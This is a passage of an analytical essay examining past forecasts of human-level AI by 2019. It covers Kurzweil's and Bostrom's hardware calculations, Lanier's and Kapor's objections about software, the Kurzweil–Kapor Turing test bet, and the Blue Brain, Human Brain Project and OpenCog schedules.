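Kurzweil also expressed the law as a small mathematical model. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the speed available:

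V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. In this version of the model, W grows in proportion to its own size, so its growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time.

To get acceleration, Kurzweil added N, the amount of money spent on computing, and assumed that it too grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

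The solution is a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially and the doubling time keeps shrinking. The 2001 essay instead gives a solution whose exponent grows with the square of time, which also accelerates but is not a double exponential. The *Singularity is Near Appendix*, from Kurzweil's 2005 book, derives the double exponential from the same equations. The essay's error did not affect his dates, because he took them from a separate formula fitted to the data.

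The model is hard to test because Kurzweil had no measure of W apart from the speed of computers, and he chose the constants to match a curve he had already drawn. Better evidence for acceleration came later from Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues, who examined six long series of data on information technology, including the speed of computation. In all six, they could reject growth at a constant exponential rate. This supports Kurzweil's claim that the rate had changed, but it doesn't show that the rate would keep rising.

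### What the formula gives for 2019

The formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century data is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11)

For 2019, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The year is 119 years after 1900, so the inner exponent is 1.19, and 3.4 to the power of 1.19 is 4.29.
2. Six times 4.29 is 25.74, and subtracting 11 leaves 14.74.
3. Ten to the power of 14.74 is about 5.5 × 10¹⁴.

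The estimate for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶, is 36 times higher. A $4,000 machine, like the one in the 1999 book, would still be nine times too slow.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000, by the formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2019 | 550,000 billion | 11 months |

The formula reaches the brain figure towards the end of 2023, matching the essay's date of "around the year 2023". The formula also reproduces three later dates in the essay, such as 2049 for $1,000 of computing to match all human brains together. But elsewhere in the essay Kurzweil wrote that personal computers would match one brain by around 2020, in line with his earlier predictions. By the formula, $1,000 would buy only about an eighteenth of the necessary speed in 2020.

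The formula gives a later date than the book mainly because it starts from a lower speed. If the book's neural computer of 1997 doubled in speed every year, $1,000 would buy 8 billion calculations per second by 2000, about three times the formula's value. The formula's doubling time is also slightly longer than a year until about 2015.

It is also uncertain how much of the hundredfold neural-network discount the curve includes. Kurzweil said that the figures from 2000 onwards assume the less demanding connection calculations. But a single smooth curve can't contain a hundredfold jump in 2000, and its value for that year is only about four times the speed that the book's figures imply for an ordinary personal computer. Removing the discount moves the date from 2023 to about 2026 if the curve includes only a fourfold discount, or to about 2030 if it includes the full hundredfold one.

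The following table gives the dates that Kurzweil calculated or stated for matching his unchanged brain figure.

| Forecast made | Machine | Growth assumed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Personal neural computer | Fourfold every 18 months | 2012 |
| 1995 | Standard personal neural computer | Fourfold every 18 months | 2020 |
| 1999 | $4,000 neural computer | Twofold every year | 2019 |
| 1999 | Ordinary personal computer | Twofold every year | 2025 |
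| 2001 | $1,000 of computing | Accelerating, by the formula | 2023 |

### Bostrom's "before 2019"

Bostrom based his date on the speed of the world's fastest computer, without relying on a law of accelerating returns or a discount for neural networks. He assumed that speed would double every two years, which he called conservative because the doubling time had historically ranged from eighteen months to two years. His target was the upper estimate of the brain's speed, 100 billion MIPS, which was five times Kurzweil's figure.

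Bostrom started from Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM was still planning and that he expected around 2005. It would run at over 1 billion MIPS. Reaching 100 billion MIPS required a hundredfold increase, or 6.6 doublings. At two years per doubling, that takes 13 years and gives 2018, hence "before 2019".

The same rule gives a much later date, 2026, if it starts from the fastest computer of 2000, which ran at 10 million MIPS. The gap is then ten thousandfold, or 13.3 doublings, which take between 26 and 27 years. Bostrom's date therefore depends on Blue Gene, which was still being designed. The plan for Blue Gene implied a hundredfold increase in five years, or a doubling every nine months. His conservative rate applies only after 2005.

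Peterson (1999), in *Simplicity makes for superfast computing*, reported that IBM had announced a five-year, $100 million programme of exploratory research to build a machine 500 times faster than any then available. Its first job would be to model how proteins fold. According to IBM's own history, however, Blue Gene/L handled 280 trillion operations per second, a little over a quarter of the planned speed. Starting from that speed in 2005, Bostrom's rule gives 2022.

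Bostrom wrote that the exact numbers "don't matter much here", because he only wanted to show that computers would almost certainly match the brain well before 2050. Even the slower calculation supports this. If the speed of the fastest computer doubled every two years from 2000 to 2050, it would end up more than three thousand times his upper estimate of the brain's speed.

### Why the brain estimate hardly mattered

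Kurzweil admitted that others had higher and lower estimates of the brain's speed, but argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his date by only a few years. The calculation uses the logarithm of the brain's speed, so making the estimate ten times higher always adds 3.3 doublings of computer speed. By his 2001 formula, a tenfold higher estimate moves the date from 2023 to 2026, and a tenfold lower one moves it to 2020. Moravec's estimate from the retina, 10¹⁴ operations per second, gives 2016. Bostrom's upper estimate, 10¹⁷, is a thousand times higher and gives 2025.

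The doubling time matters far more, because it applies to every doubling between the present and the target. The economist Kling discussed the work of Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of the popular versions of Moore's law, who argued that the data tend to show doubling times longer than the usually quoted eighteen months, perhaps nearer three years. Kling pointed out that this difference is very significant for long-term predictions like Kurzweil's.

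The next table applies different doubling times to the starting figure in Kurzweil's book, which is 1 billion calculations per second per $1,000 for a neural computer in 1997.

| Doubling time | $1,000 matches Kurzweil's brain figure | Delay if the brain is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2021 | 3.3 years |
| 18 months | 2033 | 5 years |
| 2 years | 2045 | 6.6 years |
| 3 years | 2070 | 10 years |

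A forecaster who assumed a doubling time of two years instead of one would put the date 24 years later. That is more than seven times the effect of a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power at Kurzweil's rate. Kurzweil was right that the choice of brain estimate made little difference, but only because he assumed such fast growth. His confidence in the date depended on the trend in computer prices, for which he had a century of data, and on the hope that new technologies would continue it.

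Forecasters had no comparable calculation for the software. They would have needed to know how much of the necessary software existed in 2000, how much human-level AI required, and how quickly researchers were producing the rest. Nobody had a unit for measuring any of these. A wrong estimate of the brain's computing power might put the forecast off by a few years, but the hardware calculation set no limit on how long the software might take.

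## 1999 to 2003: the objection that software would lag behind hardware

Kurzweil's critics mostly accepted that computers would go on getting faster, but doubted that this would lead to intelligent programs, or that anybody could say when. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, wrote one of the fullest attacks, *One Half a Manifesto* (Lanier, 2000). He thought that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about thirty years, but complained that programmers didn't seem to write much better software as computers got faster. He called this the "Great Shame" of computer science.

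People who said that software would lag made several different arguments. Some of these arguments count only against human-level AI by 2019, while others, if sound, would rule it out in any year.

### Fast hardware is not enough

According to Lanier, believers expected computers to "become smart as they become fast", perhaps in about 2020. Kurzweil (2001) replied in *One Half of an Argument* that this was not his position. He agreed that fast enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient. He expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain by 2020 and the software to be ready around 2030.

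Bostrom also treated hardware and software separately, because he had no rigorous way to forecast the software. He considered the only other requirement, input and output devices, trivial because cameras, loudspeakers and robot arms already existed.

So both men already accepted that a fast computer isn't enough without the right program. This point refutes forecasts that treat 2019, the hardware date, as the date for human-level AI, but not a forecast of 2029, because it gives no reason why the software should take more than ten years longer. McCarthy's version went further. He believed the computers of 1976 were already fast enough, and if he was right, we can't use the date when hardware matches the brain to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

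### Lanier on the growth of problems

Lanier argued that as computers grow, so do the problems people give them. Around 1990, indexing the files on his laptop so that he could search them by content took about an hour. Ten years later his laptop was far faster and had far more storage, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

He blamed this partly on algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow. Making a problem twice as large usually more than doubles the work. For example, suppose a laptop becomes 100 times faster while its owner goes from 1,000 files to 100,000. What happens to a job that used to take an hour depends on the method:

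| Job | Increase in work | Time on the faster laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file once | 100 times | 1 hour |
| Sort the files, using an efficient method | About 167 times | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Compare every file with every other file | 10,000 times | 100 hours |

Some methods gain much less from faster hardware. A program that finds the best set of yes-or-no choices by trying every combination has twice as much work for each extra choice. On a computer a thousand times faster, it can handle only about ten more choices in the same time.

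Indexing is a poor example of this, because the work consists mostly of reading files and sorting words. Lanier's other explanation, that disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, fits it better. If a disk holds 100 times as much and the connection is only ten times faster, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long, however fast the processor is. Kurzweil thought that responses were slow mainly because users kept demanding more from their programs. If they stopped, he wrote, faster computers would soon eliminate the delays. He invited Lanier to try a day's work on a fifteen-year-old machine.

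The argument is also less damaging to forecasts of human-level AI than to hopes for software whose tasks grow as computers improve, because the human brain stays the same size. Once researchers have a method that works at that size, each doubling of computer speed makes it run twice as fast. Bad scaling matters earlier, when researchers try to enlarge a method that works on a small problem. If the full problem is a thousand times larger and the work grows with the square of the size, they need a million times as much computing instead of a thousand times. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, the extra factor of a thousand delays the date by ten years. Only methods like trying every combination would remain out of reach indefinitely.

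Kurzweil answered that the brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. It must therefore use methods that can handle problems of the size people face. This is good evidence that such methods exist, but it does not show how long researchers would need to find them.

### Brittle programs

Lanier's other argument was that software is brittle. "Software breaks before it bends", he wrote, so it has to be perfect in a world where little else is. Large programs contain a lot of old code, and pieces written by different people for different purposes conflict in subtle ways. The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the program, since ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Hurried programmers make things worse, because planning for the next programmer is slow and expensive. Lanier thought that Moore's law caused some of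 the hurry, as companies rushed out new versions to take advantage of faster processors.

He imagined hardware improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre. Almost everyone alive would work to keep the computers running, on "a planet of helpdesks".

Kurzweil's counterexamples included speech recognition and the complex programs that landed aircraft and monitored hospital patients with few failures. In 1985, a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, required a pause between words, and needed three hours of training. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, recognized continuous speech, and needed five minutes of training. Lanier had already conceded that speech recognition had improved. Buyers got much better software, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better methods, because computers had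 also become more than a thousand times faster for the money.

His stronger reply was that human-level AI need not be a huge program written line by line. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers set up systems such as neural networks that then organise themselves in response to data and behave in ways the designer can't predict. He compared this to the way a brain develops. He estimated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information once repetitions are removed, less than Microsoft Word, while describing the brain's connections would take about a million times as much. Most of the detail must therefore come from growth and experience, and engineers would only have to design something of manageable size. This answers the objection that the program would be too complex to work, but a short design can still be hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of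 millions of years to produce the brain's.

Lanier had anticipated people who hoped that a neural network would grow until it had an insight and rewrote its own operating system. He pointed out that software and living things both have some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. In every example he knew, a layer that could change fast couldn't change much. Germs adapt to a new drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls, and small programs for web pages are quick to write but all look alike. He offered this as a possible trade-off, and a few examples can't establish that learning systems must obey it. He also noted that more than ten years of work on programs that evolve by trial and error had not improved software in general. Kurzweil agreed that nobody would get human-level AI by starting one large evolutionary program and waiting.

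McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes replies from two other Edge contributors, the historian of technology George Dyson and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dyson welcomed bad code because, he argued, faulty programs were pushing software towards the error-tolerant methods found in living cells. He recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had studied how to build reliable organisms from unreliable parts. Dyson did not say how long this change in software would take. Dennett noticed a tension in Lanier's essay between treating the believers' goal as impossible and treating it as dangerous because they might succeed. He thought the best reading was that they would fail but create something else harmful along the way.

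Kurzweil reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean", after the philosopher John Searle, who denies that running a program is enough to produce understanding. Lanier did reject the view that people are only patterns of information, but he asked readers to judge his point about real computers separately from his philosophy. Readers can do so, because someone who thinks the brain is a machine can still believe that people are bad at writing large programs.

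Lanier left open whether software is unwieldy because programmers make mistakes or because of the nature of software, and the answer determines how far into the future his argument applies. If programmers are at fault, better methods could solve the problem, and the argument only makes early dates less likely. An intrinsic difficulty would count against any date for a program built in the usual way. Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without "additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He also wrote that computers would not become superintelligent engineers if the last half century of progress in software was a guide to the next, which would rule them out until about 2050. Nobody can say when an unforeseen achievement will come, so his argument supports doubts about other people's dates better than it supports the date he implied.

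### No trend to extend

Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, granted that computers were getting bigger and faster, but argued that it didn't follow that computer science was improving exponentially too. He asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist, he wrote, could show that space exploration was winding down by starting with Sputnik and going on through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions of the 1990s. Lanier thought this extrapolation would be meaningless and Kurzweil's was essentially similar.

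He also recalled that Time magazine had predicted in 1966 that nobody in America would need to work for a living by 2000. Technology and productivity did keep growing, but work continued. The prediction failed because it wrongly assumed that this growth would remove the need to work.

Kurzweil replied that one wrong magazine article didn't discredit all discussion of trends, and that his curves became clearer as he added more machines. He wrote that nobody could imagine a calculating device from about 1901 giving better value than a computer from 2001. This reply defends the hardware trend, which Lanier had largely accepted, but does not address the doubt about software.

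Kurzweil gave one figure for software, an estimate that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with every year for the price-performance of processors. He based it on his own experience that teams of three or four people could do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three or four, a dozen people working for a year put in between nine and sixteen times as much labour. That implies a doubling time of between six and eight years, which is consistent with his estimate, but his memory of his own companies is weak evidence about the whole industry.

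Even if the figure is right, it gives no date. In the twenty years from 1999 to 2019, productivity would increase tenfold, while processors that doubled in speed every year would become a million times faster. To predict when programmers would finish human-level AI, a forecaster also has to know how much larger that job is than what a team could do in 2001:

| Size of the job, compared with a project possible in 2001 | Year at a six-year doubling time |
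|---|---|
| 10 times | 2021 |
| 100 times | 2041 |
| 1,000 times | 2061 |

Nobody knew which row was right. Each tenfold error moves the date by twenty years, whereas a tenfold error in estimating the brain's speed moved Kurzweil's hardware date by about three. He based his 2030 date on progress in brain research, not on this calculation.

Without a trend, no one could justify a confident forecast of either human-level AI by 2019 or a long delay. Bostrom wrote that the difficulty of estimating the software "holds equally" for people who felt sure that AI would remain out of reach for an extremely long time. He thought that anyone who left human-level AI out of a picture of 2050 was making a big assumption.

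We can't infer from this kind of ignorance how likely either outcome is. In 2003 the journal *Futures* printed five commentaries on Bostrom's essay, and he replied in the next issue with *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. He described his thesis as three claims: that people should assign a substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years, that the consequences would be immense, and that the possibility therefore deserved serious attention. One commentator, Ellen Jenkins, raised objections but agreed that the possibility deserved attention. A person can agree with that without accepting that the probability is substantial, because even a small chance of an immense change may be worth studying. To support a substantial probability, Bostrom needed some positive reason to expect that the software would be developed, and he looked for one in neuroscience.

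### Copying the brain

Bostrom argued that researchers could solve the software problem in principle because evolution already had, and he proposed copying its solution. One of his two routes was to give a machine the brain's learning methods and teach it like a toddler. As evidence of progress, he cited fairly good models of the first stage of vision in the cortex, and silicon versions of the retina and the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals. Computational neuroscience, the study of how brains process information, had been an active field for only about fifteen years.

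Bostrom's other route was to scan a preserved brain and simulate it. This avoids the hardest scientific question, how the whole brain thinks, but his version required machines that could take a brain apart with atomic precision. Nobody had such machines or could reliably predict when they would be built.

Kurzweil also wanted engineers to learn the brain's methods, partly by scanning it. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had built working models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. Watts's software matched the results of subtle experiments on human hearing. When he used it to prepare sound for a speech recogniser, the system could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not do. Kurzweil expected researchers to have detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, or by about 2031.

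He thought the scientists doing this work were too pessimistic because they were absorbed in its difficulties. He wrote that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could finish it in fifteen years. Finishing would take ten thousand years at a constant rate, but between thirteen and fourteen years if output doubled every year.

Biochemists could measure progress on the genome by counting the letters they had read, because each letter was about as hard to read as the next. Brain regions are harder to count and differ much more from one another. In his argument for the bet with Kapor, Kurzweil wrote that scientists had reverse engineered two dozen regions, but he told Edge that they had detailed models of "several dozen". He gave a doubling time of a year for the quality of brain scanning, but no comparable figure for the number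 of regions understood. Researchers could also check a model of hearing against what people hear, but they had no equally good test for a model of the regions that plan or reason. Progress on the easier regions might therefore be a poor guide to how long the rest would take.

In a symposium published as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the writer Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil gave his usual reply that exponential growth soon makes up for such errors, taking nine years for a factor of a thousand and 26 for a factor of a billion. His answer holds for the amount of computing, but Rothstein was worried about complexity. If the brain has more kinds of cells and more rules of wiring than expected, scientists have to discover them by experiment, and that work may not speed up as fast as computers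 do. At the six-year doubling time that Kurzweil gave for programming, making up for a thousandfold error would take sixty years.

This is the most serious objection to his date for the software, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, returned to it in 2011. It rules out 2019 for anyone who planned to get the software from neuroscience, since Kurzweil himself allowed thirty years for that and Bostrom was thinking of fifty. It would count against every date only if the brain were too complicated for people ever to understand, a possibility Bostrom mentioned without endorsing. It doesn't apply to attempts to build human-level AI without copying the brain. Kurzweil and Bostrom both accepted that there might be other routes, but neither said how long one might take.

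### The wager between Kapor and Kurzweil

In April 2002 the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, opened a website for bets on the distant future. In the first bet, Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil 2002, *Bet 1*). *Wanna Bet?* (Harmon 2002) reports that each man staked $10,000, while most people on the site bet the minimum of $1,000. The $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

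Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules, which he had prepared in consultation with Kapor:

1. A committee of three chooses three judges, and three people to compete with the computer. Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on the committee or name a substitute, and together they choose the third member.
2. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
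3. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human.
4. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human, and if its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. He may ask for earlier attempts if he pays for them or raises the money. The ranking rule makes the test harder, because a computer can fool two judges and still fail if they find the real people more convincing.

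Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, stressed that the judges could ask about anything in human experience. He could imagine a machine scoring perfectly on a college entrance test or winning the quiz show Jeopardy, since he thought these depended on remembering facts. But people have bodies and feelings, he argued, and their experiences shape what they know and say. A computer has no such experiences, so a clever judge could expose it by asking about them. Kapor added that AI researchers had long been too optimistic. In the 1980s investors funded expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's knowledge as rules, and the companies failed when the systems proved useful only in narrow fields.

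Kapor also questioned the plan to copy the brain, because scientists knew little about its architecture or about how hormones, through emotion, affect thought. He thought that calling the brain a computer was a metaphor, like the earlier comparison to a telephone switchboard, and expected scientists to abandon it in time. Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answered that the hormone system is far simpler than the brain and carries much less information. He agreed with Kapor's criticism of expert systems, but said that future machines would recognise patterns as brains do instead of following lists of rules.

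One disagreement was about machines learning by reading. Kurzweil expected engineers to build a system modelled on the brain and then educate it. Once it had basic language skills, it would read all human literature and millions of websites. In his Edge talk he estimated that a machine could get a twenty-year education in a few weeks or days and then pass on what it had learned to other machines. He was counting on the software to acquire most of its knowledge itself, so that people wouldn't have to write it all down as rules.

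Kapor objected that people learn mainly by experience and that books come later. Most of what they know about moving, seeing and feeling is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. A machine couldn't find this knowledge in books, so it might know a great deal but have obvious gaps. Kurzweil called this Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that machines would have real or virtual bodies, and would learn by interacting with people and by watching people interact with one another online.

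He could also have replied that the judges communicate only by text, so if some knowledge can't be put into words, the human candidates can't put it into their messages either. Kapor wrote that people speak about their physical experiences "in a multitude of meaningful ways", and much of that talk ends up in print. Kapor's argument therefore needs the narrower claim that experience helps people answer unexpected questions in ways that no amount of reading could teach. Nobody could test that claim in 2002 because no machine had processed enough text.

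If Kapor was right about reading, his objection applies to 2019, 2029 and any later date until machines have bodies and something like a human life. He wrote that it was impossible to foresee when, "or even if", a machine would fool a judge. But his objection concerns whether machines can pass for people, which is a narrower ability than doing intellectual work. Kurzweil pointed out that a computer would need to be more intelligent than a person to pass, because it would have to invent a convincing life story and defend it for hours. By his account, human-level AI could therefore exist and he could still lose the bet.

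Lanier worried, conversely, that a machine might pass because people had lowered their standards. He thought this was already happening when Americans took out unnecessary loans to improve the credit ratings that simple programs gave them. Kapor and Kurzweil's rules guard somewhat against undemanding judges by requiring long interviews and human competitors. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed an easier version of the test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it. Language models have since passed other short versions. Barnett (2020) opened a question about the wager on the forecasting website Metaculus, where forecasters have given Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

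## 2009 to 2014: two projects that promised the software by 2019

Kurzweil and Bostrom did not plan to write the software for human-level AI themselves, but two research groups took on work of that kind and gave dates for finishing it. Markram's Blue Brain Project, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, set out to copy a brain in a computer, which resembled Kurzweil's brain-scanning route but on a much shorter schedule. The developers of OpenCog wanted to design their own thinking machine and saw no need to imitate the brain closely.

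### What Blue Brain simulated

Markram started in 2005 with an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer and a small piece of rat cortex. He thought of the human cortex as about a million copies of one module, the neocortical column, which evolution had duplicated until there was no more room in the skull. If he was right, a good model of one column would bring him much closer to a model of the whole cortex. But according to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*, neuroscientists were still debating the size and location of these columns in 2008.

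In his TED talk, Markram explained how his team had built its column:

1. Over 15 years, they took rat cortex apart, catalogued its neurons, and made three-dimensional digital models of tens of thousands of them.
2. They packed 10,000 model neurons into a virtual column. Where the branches of two neurons met, a synapse could form, and the column ended up with about 10 million synapses.
3. They added equations for how a neuron produces an electrical pulse and how the pulse releases chemicals at a synapse.
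4. They loaded each neuron onto its own processor, stimulated the column and watched the electrical patterns that appeared.

Markram said that simulating the neocortex took only a handful of equations and a very big computer. On this view, the problem was mostly hardware, which he could expect to arrive on time. But the equations contain numbers, such as how strongly a kind of cell responds to a given voltage, that researchers have to measure or estimate for every kind of cell. The equations also don't specify which cells connect to which.

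Markram and his colleagues published a larger model in *Reconstruction and simulation of neocortical microcircuitry* (2015). It covered 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with about 31,000 neurons of 207 types, 8 million connections and 37 million synapses. The team inferred this wiring rather than tracing it in a real rat. They placed the model neurons, found where their branches overlapped, and kept only as many synapses as measurements of real tissue allowed. According to the Blue Brain Project, the algorithm needed millions of times less data than mapping the synapses by experiment. The model reproduced the results of a range of experiments on brain slices and living animals, which is good evidence that the inferred wiring was roughly right on average.

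The next table compares the project's models with a human brain of 86 billion neurons. The last row gives the final count from the Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources*.

| Year | Model | Neurons | How many times more a human brain has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Column of rat cortex | 10,000 | 8.6 million |
| 2015 | Block of a young rat's cortex | 31,000 | 2.8 million |
| 2019 | Draft wiring of the mouse neocortex | 10 million | 8,600 |
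| 2023 | Larger region of a young rat's cortex | 4 million | 21,000 |
| 2024 | All neurons modelled | 70 million | 1,200 |

The 2019 model was a statistical draft of the connections, intended as the basis for later simulations. In the detailed models of rat cortex alone, the number of neurons doubled about every nineteen months between 2009 and 2023. To reach 86 billion neurons within ten years, the team would have had to double the number every five months. At the actual rate, they would get there in about 2046. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac, a member and critic of the later Human Brain Project, reports in *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021) that Blue Brain's official end-point had moved to 2050.

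### What a human copy would still have needed

Size was only one of the difficulties. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and what a person knows depends largely on which of them are strong. A modeller who fills in the wiring from rules based on averages gets a typical brain that has learned nothing. Markram said his team had not trained the column, and Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the team's final mouse models as averages rather than exact copies of any particular brain.

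A complete human model of this kind would therefore have to learn almost everything, so its builders, like Bostrom's, would need to know the brain's learning rules. Blue Brain and its collaborators were still working out those rules in 2022, when they published a model of how synapses change in one major class of cortical neuron.

They would also need data on human cells. Blue Brain's data came largely from slices of rat or mouse brain, recorded at room temperature. Frégnac objected that such data have no link to behaviour or perception, so nobody could use them to check whether the simulated activity did anything useful.

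The science writer John Horgan argued in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!* (2010) that a working brain also needs a body or something like one. The simulations of the time could not sense or move anything, and their activity looked like that of a brain asleep or having a seizure. Horgan's deeper objection was that neuroscientists did not know what to include in a simulation. Most assumed that the neuron and its electrical pulse were the basic units, but the brain might also process information at levels above and below them, and nobody knew what code it used.

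Researchers disagreed about how much detail a brain simulation needed. In November 2009 Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced a simulation with about as many neurons as a cat's brain, and won a major supercomputing prize for it. Markram, who thought Modha's neurons were far too simple for the program to count as a simulation of a cat's brain, protested to IBM in an open letter. The neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski recounts the quarrel in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* (2010). Modha's simulation had about a hundred thousand times as many neurons as Markram's. A forecaster who wanted to extrapolate progress in brain simulation would first have had to decide whether neuron count or detail was the right measure.

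A test of success could have settled this, but the project had none that its critics accepted. Frégnac contrasts it with the Moon landings, which succeeded if the astronauts came home safely. Blue Brain's modellers took encouragement from waves of activity that resembled those in real brains, but much simpler models produce similar waves. In 2015, Christof Koch and Michael Buice proposed a version of the Turing test in which an expert tries to tell recordings of real tissue from recordings of simulated tissue. They advised modellers to add a mechanism only if it made a difference a trained observer could detect. By that standard, much of Blue Brain's detail was probably irrelevant to some of its main results.

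A simulation might pass even this test and still work differently inside, because different combinations of signals inside a neuron can produce the same pulses. The obvious test for human-level AI is whether the model can do intellectual work, which an untrained piece of rat cortex can't do.

### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission selected the Human Brain Project, a much larger venture led by Markram, as one of its two flagship research programmes. Work began that October. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), the project was promised €1 billion and eventually received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the European Union.

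The applicants wanted to build computing infrastructure for neuroscience and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", according to the grant proposal quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). Matching what a brain can compute is a goal for AI as well as for medicine, so the proposal makes it harder to accept Markram's later explanation that he had wanted only a test bed for scientists' hypotheses.

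In 2014, within a year of the project's start, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut much of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter complaining that the project was poorly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. Markram told Scientific American that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". In February 2015 the project's board replaced the committee with a larger one.

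The argument was partly about who got the money, but the cut also affected the science. Researchers who build a brain up from its cells need to know what the finished circuits should do, and cognitive neuroscientists studied that. Mediators recommended that the project bring this work back and set concrete goals it could reach in the time available. The project did so and focused more on shared tools and data.

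Markram's ten-year deadline for building a working human brain passed in July 2019. Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* (2019) marked the anniversary with the sentence "He did not succeed." The following month Blue Brain announced its draft wiring of the mouse neocortex, a first description of the connections in that part of the mouse's brain.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 without a simulation of the whole brain. Its researchers had mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions and built a detailed map of part of the hippocampus, with 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They had also made personalised brain models to help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures, and doctors were testing these models in a trial with 356 patients. These results are useful, but Frégnac complained to Scientific American, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain". Pipa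 and colleagues, who assessed the project for the Commission, rated it much more highly than Frégnac did, but still judged that attempts to connect the brain's smallest parts with behaviour were at an early stage. They noted that most researchers lacked the computing resources for large models at the level of single cells.

Money and management may explain part of this. The Human Brain Project received about 60 percent of the funding it had been promised and lost time to internal quarrels. Blue Brain offers a partial check, because it kept its own funding from the Swiss government and Markram led it until it closed at the end of 2024. After nearly twenty years, it still had only models of the mouse brain, simplified in the less known areas, and of parts of rat and human brains. More money would have bought measurements and computers, but the modellers still would not have known which details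 mattered.

### OpenCog's design

OpenCog began in 2008, led by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and entrepreneur. Its developers said they aimed to build a system with the common sense and everyday general intelligence of a person, which would also exceed human abilities in some ways because it ran on a computer. This goal is a little more demanding than what most authors mean by human-level AI.

They planned to combine several programs, each good at a different kind of thinking, around a store of knowledge called the AtomSpace, a network of linked concepts that every program could read and change. Suppose a game character controlled by OpenCog is playing hide-and-seek. A vision program, DeSTIN, recognises a wall of blocks and records it in the AtomSpace. A reasoning program, PLN, infers from uncertain facts that another player is probably behind the wall. A learning program, MOSES, tries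 many small programs for searching, keeps those that work best and varies them. Another component allocates computing time among facts, and a language program, RelEx, analyses the sentences a human player types.

The developers expected the programs to help one another. MOSES, for example, would analyze which of PLN's past chains of reasoning had been productive, and PLN would use the result to choose better ones. OpenCog's *Roadmap* (2011) sets out the first two years in detail. The last row of the table comes from the developers' longer schedule.

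| Due | Stage |
|---|---|
| July 2011 | A game character learns about a world of blocks from a human player and answers questions in simple English |
| October 2011 | The same abilities work more reliably, and the public can download the software |
| March 2012 | The character plays hide-and-seek, which requires it to reason about what others know, and uses computer vision |
| June 2012 | These abilities become more robust |
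| December 2012 | Version 1.0, a toolkit for building intelligent game characters, in which MOSES and PLN learn from each other |
| 2019 to 2021 | "Full-On Human Level AGI" |

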